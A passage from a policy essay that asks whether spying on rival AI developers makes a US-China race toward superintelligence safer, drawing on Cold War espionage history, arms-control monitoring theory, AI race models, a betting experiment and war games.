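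Arnold also thinks progress may come in sudden bursts, leaving too little time for spies to report and for governments to check the reports. Development is spread across many companies and sites, with at least a dozen labs in the United States alone. He believes China can spy more easily than the United States, because American labs have poor security and Chinese ones are probably harder to infiltrate. He warns that spying may itself increase tension.

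Dan Hendrycks, who helped propose the sabotage arrangement, and his colleague Khoja replied the next month in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agreed that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but said that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without the proposal. They want states to supplement espionage with agreed verification, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They also argued that states would probably have time to react, since most projections allow months or years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence.

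This defense of the proposal is reasonable, but it means conceding Arnold's main point about what governments can see today. Months might not be long enough either. Horinger's estimated computing power more than quadrupled in less than six months, and Epoch built its timeline from a few high-resolution pictures.

Hendrycks and Khoja have better support for their claim that the biggest data centers are too large and too hot to hide easily. Epoch can tell from commercial satellite images that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, so a government with its own satellites can presumably do better. Such images would help with the serious fear that a rival has secretly built much more computing power than anyone knew, but very little with the fear that it has discovered a better way to use what it has.

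The DeepSeek case is also less alarming than Arnold suggests. R1 scored about 140 on Epoch's index, 3 points below OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier. A clever algorithm had brought a Chinese developer closer to the frontier than many Americans expected, but it hadn't put China ahead.

### What spies have taken and what agencies have missed

A good deal of public evidence shows that China collects American AI technology, but much less shows that it has stolen the weights of a leading model. Lohn's testimony from April 2026 covers recruited researchers, smuggled chips and accusations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company that Chinese developers trained models on the outputs of American ones. He discusses the theft of weights as something China may want to do but gives no example of it.

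Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It can pass on some of the other model's abilities without covert access to its weights, since it requires only that the developer has made the model available. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its model Claude, according to Axios's June report. In September, three US security agencies called such efforts "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

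A successful theft of weights might never become public, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as "remarkably lax". In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Lohn, however, thinks China had limited motives to steal AI until recently, when the leading models began to offer a real advantage in cyber operations.

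There is little public evidence of how well American agencies judge foreign AI, and most of it reflects poorly on them. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, and The Cipher Brief, which Arnold quotes, took this as a sign that intelligence agencies had not properly warned them. In June 2026, Axios reported that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with leading American models faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

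Americans couldn't agree on the size of their lead, even though China's published models were available to everyone. That month President Trump said the United States was beating China "by a lot". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. Some of this disagreement is about what to measure, since a country can be close behind on test scores and far behind on chips.

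In both known cases of surprise, Americans had underestimated their rival. The argument for spying depends on the opposite mistake, overestimating a rival, as Americans did with the missile gap. Better intelligence on DeepSeek would have made Washington more worried in 2024. But two press accounts are a small sample, and agencies' successes would probably stay secret. Nobody in Washington was close to attacking China over its AI models, either, so these cases are weak evidence of how officials would estimate a rival's progress if they thought superintelligence was months away.

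American officials may still be overestimating the threat in another way. Lohn warns against assuming that China wants what American companies want, a mistake similar to one American analysts made about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. He thinks American developers are racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. If he is right, a stolen copy of a Chinese model would correct Americans' tendency to underestimate China's abilities, but not their excessive fear of its aims.

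## Can spying reassure if it is secret and could also serve an attack?

A country may be unable to do much about a rival's satellites photographing its data centers, even if it knows about them, but it can throw out a spy it discovers inside one of its AI companies. Early and Gartzke, whose statistics link satellites to fewer bloody disputes, call satellite surveillance "public" espionage because it keeps working after the target finds out. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it. So even if satellites made the Cold War safer, a covert copy of a rival's best model might not have the same effect.

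CSIS's *When Is More Actually Less?* makes a similar distinction between Cold War warning systems and newer ones. The old radars and seabed microphones stayed in place and detected missiles or submarines that came within range, but a state that wants to see inside a computer network has to enter it. CSIS lists eight features that can make a surveillance method dangerous in a crisis, including intrusiveness, reliance on secrecy and the creation of new options for attack. Small satellites may have three of these features, while cyber espionage can have seven, all except destructiveness.

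### Access that ends when someone finds it

Early and Gartzke point out in a Lowy Institute article that a government whose spies find a gap in an enemy's defenses gains little by telling the enemy, who would presumably close it. The government is therefore tempted to save the secret for an attack instead of using it to bargain.

In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, according to Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter if they found out. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

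Access to a computer network can also end by accident. In *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), a set of reviews by Nye, Kollars and colleagues of a book on hacking between states, Rebecca Slayton notes that the target may change its system at any moment and shut out an intruder it never noticed. The spying government then has to guess whether its rival updated some software, caught the intruder or went silent to hide something, and in a crisis it could easily guess wrong.

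The earlier example of a government considering a strike shows when fragile access becomes dangerous. The government would lose 100 from a hostile breakthrough, and it puts the chance of one at 20 percent. It would lose 30 from a strike without inside access, but only 15 with it. If the access lasts another month, the government will learn for certain whether the breakthrough is coming, and nothing bad can happen before then. If it waits and strikes only if the breakthrough is coming, it loses 0.2 × 15 = 3 on average, compared with 15 if it strikes today. But if the access ends first, the government will still put the chance of a breakthrough at 20 percent and would again lose 30 from a strike, so it will hold back and lose 20 on average.

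Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the access within the month exceeds about 71 percent. Access that might disappear someday therefore creates little pressure to attack, although a warning that the rival is about to find the intruder could create a lot.

Intelligence agencies also have a reason not to act on what they know. Jon Lindsay, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that hackers often use the same methods to steal information and to do damage. A failed attack reveals the method and ends the spying, so an agency that values its access will usually choose not to attack. For example, the United States tracked Soviet submarines for years without attacking them.

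Stolen weights are harder to lose than other covert access. A developer that discovers the theft can fix the vulnerability but can't get the copy back, so the thief doesn't have to use the copy before losing it, though it will still go out of date.

### What the watched side doesn't know

Spying can reassure the government that does it without reassuring its rival. Suppose two governments each fear an attack by the other, and neither wants one. A spy convinces the first government that the second is harmless, so the chance that the first will attack falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. The second government doesn't know about the spy, so it still puts the chance at 60 percent. In Schelling's simplest model, a government holds back only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50 percent. The second government therefore attacks, even though the first has become much less likely to.

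The first government could reveal what it knows, but this is hard to do without losing the source. Green and Long compare the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about it. A rival may not believe a government that only says it has a spy, but proof would help the rival find the spy.

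A later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020), examines when states reveal secret capabilities in peacetime. It finds that they are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the rival may struggle to respond. Green and Long's 2017 essay gives an example. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and it would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet air defense force to change its procedures. But the United States apparently told Moscow nothing about Canopy Wing, an alleged program to disrupt Soviet military communications, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

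By this reasoning, a state would very rarely admit to having a source inside a frontier developer, because such a source is hard to replace and the developer might be able to shut it out within days.

Secrecy can even keep the reassurance from reaching the spying government's own officials. Green and Long describe how the United States restricts its most sensitive programs to a short list of people. In war games, players without access have to trust that a secret capability exists and will work. One organizer called such a capability "magic pixie dust". A general who hasn't seen the intelligence from inside a rival's AI program may keep planning for the worst, as members of Congress did when Eisenhower kept the U-2's findings from them.

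All this limits the benefits of covert access but doesn't eliminate them. The argument for spying mainly requires the government considering a first strike to be well informed, whether or not its rival knows that it is. If both governments have good spies, both can be calm, though neither can rely on the other being calm.

### The spy plane and the summit

A government may also know that a rival is spying on it and choose to say nothing. Soviet radar tracked American U-2 spy planes from their first flights over the Soviet Union in 1956. After some early private protests, Khrushchev mostly kept quiet, because complaining in public would have shown that he couldn't stop the flights. His silence lasted until Soviet air defenses shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960, about two weeks before he was due to meet the American, British and French leaders in Paris to discuss Berlin and a ban on nuclear tests.

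American officials assumed that the pilot was dead and said that a weather research plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive and recovered much of the plane. Eisenhower accepted responsibility for the flights. At the Paris summit, Khrushchev demanded an apology and punishment for those responsible. Eisenhower said that the flights had stopped and wouldn't resume, but he refused to apologize. The summit collapsed, and Khrushchev withdrew an invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union.

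The summit might have failed anyway, since the two sides were far apart on Berlin. But the flight gave Khrushchev a reason to walk out, and the United States lost the U-2's coverage of the Soviet Union while it still feared a missile gap. Khrushchev had known about the flights for nearly four years and could tolerate them privately, but the wreckage and the false cover story publicly humiliated both governments. American satellites began returning pictures of the same territory that August without causing a comparable crisis.

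A government that discovers a spy in its leading AI company might also prefer to keep it quiet. It would have less control over the news if a private security firm or the company itself found the intruder first. Ben Buchanan, whose book the roundtable reviews, says that outside researchers have exposed hacking operations that probably cost tens of millions of dollars. No comparable private security industry existed during the Cold War.

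### Planted evidence

A government that finds a spy can leave him in place and control what he sees. In the early 1980s, French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, which showed what Western technology the KGB was trying to steal. Green and Long report that the United States allegedly used the file to feed the Soviets false information, including about stealth aircraft.

The deception seems to have misled Soviet officials about how stealth worked without making them doubt that it worked. In 1988, the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat, but it had no evidence that they had a system to counter it. Green and Long think this combination may have strengthened deterrence. If so, a spy can get the details wrong and still give his government a roughly accurate idea of the danger.

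Deception about an AI program could be more dangerous, because a developer might want to hide how advanced its program was. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival has a secret, very advanced model, and its spy has an 80 percent chance of finding the model if it exists. If the spy finds only an ordinary model, the government lowers its estimate to about 12 percent, well below the 30 percent at which it would strike. But suppose a rival with such a model would have a 75 percent chance of noticing the spy and steering him toward the ordinary one. Then the same report lowers the government's estimate only to about 35 percent, which is still high enough for it to strike.

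A spy's report can fail to reassure his government even if nobody has deceived him, because the government may suspect that somebody might have. Soviet leaders had this suspicion about their best sources in the West. A rival that fears an attack has the most reason to plant reassuring evidence, so reassuring evidence is the hardest to trust. A weak state that relies on bluffing may instead want a spy to find something frightening.

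A working model is harder to fake than a document, because a state that steals one can test it, and no developer can plant a model more capable than its best. But a developer can easily plant a weaker model as a decoy, since it has plenty of old ones. A stolen model, like a published one, therefore shows only the minimum a rival is capable of.

Covert access still has one advantage over overt observation. A rival can't stage a show for a spy it doesn't know about, just as NATO couldn't for Rupp. Satellites and foreign attachés see what a government leaves in view. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked invincible, while more capable American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. An undetected spy in the shipyard would have had a better idea of which ships were stronger.

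### An intrusion that looks like an attack

Defenders who find an intruder in their network often can't tell what the intruder wants. Buchanan explains why in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A state that wants a precise cyberweapon ready for war usually has to enter the target's network well in advance, study it and design the weapon to fit. It may do this only as a precaution, but a government that finds the intruder could conclude that an attack is coming and try to strike first.

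*The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) describes Nitro Zeus, an American operation from early in the Obama administration. Hackers entered Iran's financial, transport and air defense systems to prepare for war in case nuclear diplomacy failed. An Iranian official who discovered them would have had trouble telling whether the Americans expected war or expected to avoid it.

States also break into networks for defense. American hackers once broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their tools, past victims and future targets. But the same access would have let the Americans do damage. Buchanan points out that the attackers who wiped data at companies such as Sony and Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires.

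Volt Typhoon is a more recent example of how a victim interprets an intrusion. It is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers whose activities the company made public in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war, because their targets and behavior did not fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement.

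The agencies reached this conclusion mainly from where the hackers were and how they behaved, not from any damage. Unlike a water utility, a frontier developer has many secrets worth years of spying, so it would probably suspect theft before sabotage. But an intruder who can reach a training run may also be able to corrupt the data or delete the results. If governments adopted the proposal to deter each other by threatening sabotage, a developer would have more reason to assume that an intruder planned it.

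Buchanan thinks a government's reaction to an intrusion depends on how much it trusts the intruding state, how important the network is and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. In a race for superintelligence between hostile states, all three would probably make the victim more alarmed.

Lindsay doubts that any of this leads to war. In war games, American officials and officers were reluctant to use cyber operations early in a crisis because these seemed too provocative, and later because conventional force seemed more effective. Governments that discover intrusions have usually done nothing or responded with restraint, and Lindsay thinks hacking may give rivals a way to compete without fighting. An intrusion that reveals the intruder's strength might persuade the victim to make concessions. The American reaction to Volt Typhoon fits this view. The government warned companies and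 removed the hackers' software from hundreds of hijacked routers.

Buchanan acknowledged in 2018 that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a physical strike. But he gave an example of officials badly misreading an intrusion. In 1998, when the United States was close to conflict with Iraq, somebody broke into American military networks, and senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to launch a crippling attack. The intruders were three teenagers and a 20-year-old who had done it for fun. Buchanan worries most that leaders will make a mistake like this during a crisis, when they are less inclined to be patient.

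Lindsay has the better evidence so far, because states have discovered many intrusions and none has started a major war. But few of those discoveries came when a government thought it was about to lose its ability to defend itself, so the record is a better guide to intrusions in ordinary times than to one in the last months of a race for superintelligence.

Access that allows sabotage may also give a frightened government an alternative to bombing. Slayton describes the American and Israeli intrusion into Iran's uranium enrichment plants as such an alternative. The attackers used a computer worm called Stuxnet to damage centrifuges while some Israelis were calling for airstrikes. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but if Stuxnet helped delay that attack, the access helped keep the peace because it allowed sabotage.

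### A photograph can't be launched

A rival that steals an AI model can use it, whereas a photograph of a missile only helps the rival count missiles and aim at them. Even if the rival only wants to test the model, the victim has to assume that the rival now has all the model's abilities, including any skill at hacking or weapons research. The rival could also search the copy for weaknesses and exploit them in the victim's systems that run the same model.

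This makes stealing weights a poor way to reassure both sides. The rival may be calmer, but the victim has lost part of its lead and can't recover it. If the victim believes the thief will soon catch up, it may consider a preventive attack itself. Katzke and Futerman add that if a developer tries to stop such thefts by concentrating its work in a few heavily guarded places, it would be easier to destroy in a single attack.

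A spy could do less harm by copying only test results or a development schedule than by copying the model's weights. But a spy who can reach those files may be able to reach the weights too, and the developer may not be able to tell which files the spy reached.

### Enough to reassure, but not enough to harm

Monitoring that both sides agree to avoids some of these problems, but it can also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states sign so few arms agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough for one side to be confident that the other isn't cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states won't reach an agreement.

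Suppose a rival would spend 20 on a secret program and gain 50 if it escaped detection, but nothing if it didn't. The rival will cheat unless monitoring has at least a 60 percent chance of catching it. But monitoring also reveals targets, which makes a strike less costly. Without monitoring, a strike would cost the other government 30, and it would attack even an honest rival if the cost fell below 15. If each 10 points of detection lower the cost by 2, it reaches 15 at 75 percent detection, so any level between 60 and 75 percent prevents both cheating and attack. If each 10 points lower the cost by 3, it reaches 15 at 50 percent, so monitoring good enough to deter cheating would also lead the other government to attack an honest rival.

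In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, if monitoring revealed nothing useful for an attack, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They could increase the monitoring until the chance of detection was high enough to deter cheating. The monitoring would never have to be perfect, because a cheater who was caught would lose the benefits of the deal.

Iraq seems to have faced a severe form of this trade-off. The office that had hidden its weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting an inspection request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman think this danger explains his obstruction better than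 the usual view that he wanted Iran to fear his weapons. He may well have had both motives. Either way, American officials wrongly took his secrecy as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

Espionage can help states avoid the trade-off when the weapons are hard to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without sending inspectors to each other's shipyards. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon learn of any new one. The same governments couldn't agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to help against Germany.

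This is some of the best historical support for allowing spying, since it made possible an agreement that would otherwise have needed inspectors. But the spies only had to notice enormous ships, while finding a better training method for AI would require much deeper access.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to limit what inspectors saw. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, then realized it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two countries' 1987 treaty let inspectors monitor one missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. A government could cheat elsewhere, but both sides thought the inspections would catch enough cheating.

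New technology doesn't necessarily make such compromises easier. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) warns that a tool that is better at checking an agreement may also be better at gathering military secrets. Vaynman proposes judging a technology by how much it improves a state's ability to monitor others, whether states can demonstrate control over the information it collects, and how it affects concealment. Covertly copying a rival's weights greatly improves monitoring, but it makes control over the information very hard to demonstrate, because the rival has no say in what the spy takes or who sees it.

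Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about an agreement limited to superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centers visible to satellites, and suggest keeping these apart from computers that run military AI so that inspectors learn fewer secrets. They also argue that monitoring could be enough even if it is far from perfect. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

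That low threshold depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that winning the race is worth much less than avoiding it. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 percent sure of its rival. They also acknowledge that better algorithms might make a superintelligence project much smaller and harder to distinguish from ordinary AI work. Inspectors would then have to examine code and training methods, the same information a rival would need to catch up.

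## Does knowing a rival's progress make an AI race safer?

An AI race can end badly even if nobody attacks. A state that fears losing may skip safety work to finish sooner, and so release a system it can't control. Learning how far a rival has come could make such a state more careful or more reckless. Most research on this question uses mathematical models, though a few studies use experiments or simulation games.

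### Why ignorance can be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest performance wins. The chance that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's does, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival whose AI works is as bad as a disaster.

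In this model, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Spying can move teams from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, that change raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 percent in the model's formulas.

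Knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. This knowledge can still make the race safer when enmity is low and capability matters little. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they also know their rivals'.

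Suppose the stronger of two states has a capability of 1.2, and both have an enmity of 0.9. The table shows the chance of disaster for three possible rivals. The last two columns extend the model to a case that Armstrong and colleagues did not cover, in which one state has a spy and the other doesn't suspect it.

| Weaker state's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both | Only the weaker state has a spy | Only the stronger state has a spy |
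|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 56% | 77% | 18% |
| 1.1 | 37% | 89% | 47% | 32% |

Without information about its rival, the stronger state chooses a safety level of 0.63 in every row. If both states know that the weaker one has a capability of 0.8, the stronger state chooses 0.44 instead, which is low enough to deter the weaker state from trying to win. To catch up, the weaker state would have to cut its own safety to 0.04. Winning at that level would be worth 0.04 to it, no more than it gets by letting the stronger state win (0.1 × 0.44).

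A spy working for the stronger state never raises the risk in this example, because the stronger state learns how much safety it can add and still win. A spy working for the weaker state shows it exactly how many precautions to drop to overtake its rival. That makes no difference if the weaker state is too far behind to catch up, but otherwise it raises the risk. The benefit of spying therefore depends heavily on which state has the spy, which a comparison between open and secret races can't show.

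### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best performance always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same choice between safety and performance but lets the state that is behind sometimes win. If two states' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

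The number m measures how decisive the race is. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 2 and 88 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions, in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or their own and their rivals'. They liken the last to a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep.

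When states know both capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, since the one behind has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful, but they cut corners on safety if they are close. How much they cut depends on m. For two states that know they are equally capable, the model's payoffs imply a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero when m is 2, 63 percent when m is 6, and 89 percent when m is 20.

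Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that knows it is weak, but not how strong its rival is, may take reckless risks to win. When the outcome depends heavily on luck, some of these attempts succeed and put an unsafe system into use.

Public information is therefore safer unless small leads decide the race. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous once m passes 6, the point at which a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

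Openness doesn't always add much danger. In the same example, the formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a 49 percent chance of disaster whether or not the states know each other's capabilities. If capabilities ranged up to 2.5 instead, the chance would be 32 percent with openness and 19 percent without it.

Nobody has measured m for the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field and to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

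If AI follows this pattern, openness would help most early in the race and could do harm near the end. That would weaken the argument for spying, which mostly concerns the last months before a decisive strategic advantage. Enmity would probably also be high by then, since each state would expect to lose a great deal if the other won.

### Do past races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to several Cold War races, and it fits the American response to Sputnik fairly well. The Soviet launch in October 1957 showed the Americans that their rival was slightly ahead. Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then pushed the delayed American satellite program forward, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit within four months. But the space race endangered few people, so it is better evidence that seeing a close rival makes a state hurry than that it makes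 a state accept catastrophic risk.

The missile gap is a weaker example. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans raced because they wrongly believed they were far behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But by their own figures, most of the American buildup, from 40 long-range missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, came after the Americans knew they were ahead.

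The atomic bomb is a similar case. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research, later said he would not have done so if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. But Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war. Knowing that a rival is weak may keep a race from starting but do little to slow a program that is already funded and under way.

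### What the models leave out

Neither model lets a state attack, but information that makes an accident less likely could make a preventive attack more likely, and vice versa. In the models, a state that learns it is far behind tries less hard to catch up, so the leader can take more care. A real government that learned it was far behind might instead decide that the danger was great enough to attack. Two states that learn they are level have less reason to fear falling behind soon, but more reason to cut corners.

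The models also treat capability as fixed, so they can't show what happens when stolen weights help the weaker state catch up. In the table, increasing the weaker state's capability from 0.8 to 1.1 raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 89 percent when both states know where they stand. Theft can also add a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that spreading a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. But in an earlier model by Stafford and others, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a larger gap is more dangerous when enmity is high, so catching up would reduce the danger.

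Both models also take the amount of information as given, but states can choose how much to reveal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to make developers more secretive. If so, a race may become harder to observe as it becomes more dangerous.

Finally, each state in these models chooses its safety level only once, so neither can make its caution depend on the other's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high enough, they can hold back without any outside authority, because each expects that if it races, the other will too.

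In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, and firms can hide new models for four months. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe pace will gain a lead of two months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. If the rival could find out in one month, the lead would be only two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms seeking profit, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

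This is the best theoretical case for watching a rival's unreleased models, but the watching helps by revealing that the rival has broken an understanding between the two sides, rather than by showing who is ahead. Each side must also expect the other to notice a violation, so spying that the rival doesn't suspect helps little.

### An experiment in falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing one rival. In every round, players chose either Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and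 each later round.

The winner received a £2 prize but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group.

Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and whether people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. They found no significant effect of either. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which differed modestly from the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

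The clearest pattern, found in an unplanned analysis, was that players tended to copy their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe as after an opponent chose Safe. For example, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe choice would have about a 70 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After both players chose Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

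The experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made players safer, because everyone could always see the opponent's last choice, position and accumulated risk. The copying suggests that visibility could spread caution as well as recklessness. Players also couldn't attack each other, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike the shared disaster in the models.

### Games in which players could steal and attack

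*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, allows theft and attack. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies, and can keep research and other actions secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

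The theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events. It often came late and surprised the victims, who lost a lead they had spent the whole game building. The facilitators came to see such thefts as one of the most likely triggers for a major war near the end of an AI race. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In the facilitators' example, China and the company Tencent learn from public research or cyber espionage that Alphabet is close to the most advanced AI in the game, and launch a cyber operation to halt the work or steal the result.

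Here, knowledge of the leader's progress prompts the attack, which is the opposite of what the argument for spying predicts. But secrecy didn't keep the games stable either. The facilitators noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilizing than building up cyber power, perhaps because everyone could see the forces, while teams could develop cyber power in secret.

Openness also had drawbacks. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. No team ever delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this option in almost every game.

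These observations help identify ways a race could go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how likely each one is. The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of many actions themselves and wrote the paper largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules gave players cyber power and rewarded them for winning. The facilitators didn't run matching games with and without espionage, so they can't tell whether the attacks would have happened without it.

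### A crisis with an unknown rival

An experiment by the think tank CSIS came closer to isolating the effect of information. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games, run in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups whose briefings differed only in their information about the rival's AI. One group got an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and the other was told that this was unknown.

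Each player chose three responses to the crisis from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. In both groups, more than 60 percent of players combined different kinds of measures, and nobody chose only military ones.

The discussions did differ. Players who didn't know about the rival's AI put more effort into diplomacy and wanted each side to understand what the other had, which they thought would make the situation more stable. Instead of striking first, they wanted more surveillance to find out what the rival had, though some worried that this would undermine their attempts to calm the crisis.

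CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's AI make escalation more likely, but only after fighting has begun. In the later rounds of the game, the rival attacked the ally and then struck the players' own early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases. Players had to choose which parts of the rival's military network to disrupt, and a mistake could blind the rival and lead it to fear a nuclear attack.

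The lack of a difference in the first round is weak evidence that information doesn't matter. If CSIS divided the players about evenly, it had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, such as 25 percent of one group and 75 percent of the other choosing the same measure. The players also faced a rival that used AI to help run its armed forces, not one that might soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. They had little reason to consider a preventive attack, so the games mostly tested whether ignorance makes an ordinary crisis more dangerous.

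## Would shutting spies out of AI companies make a rival more likely to attack?

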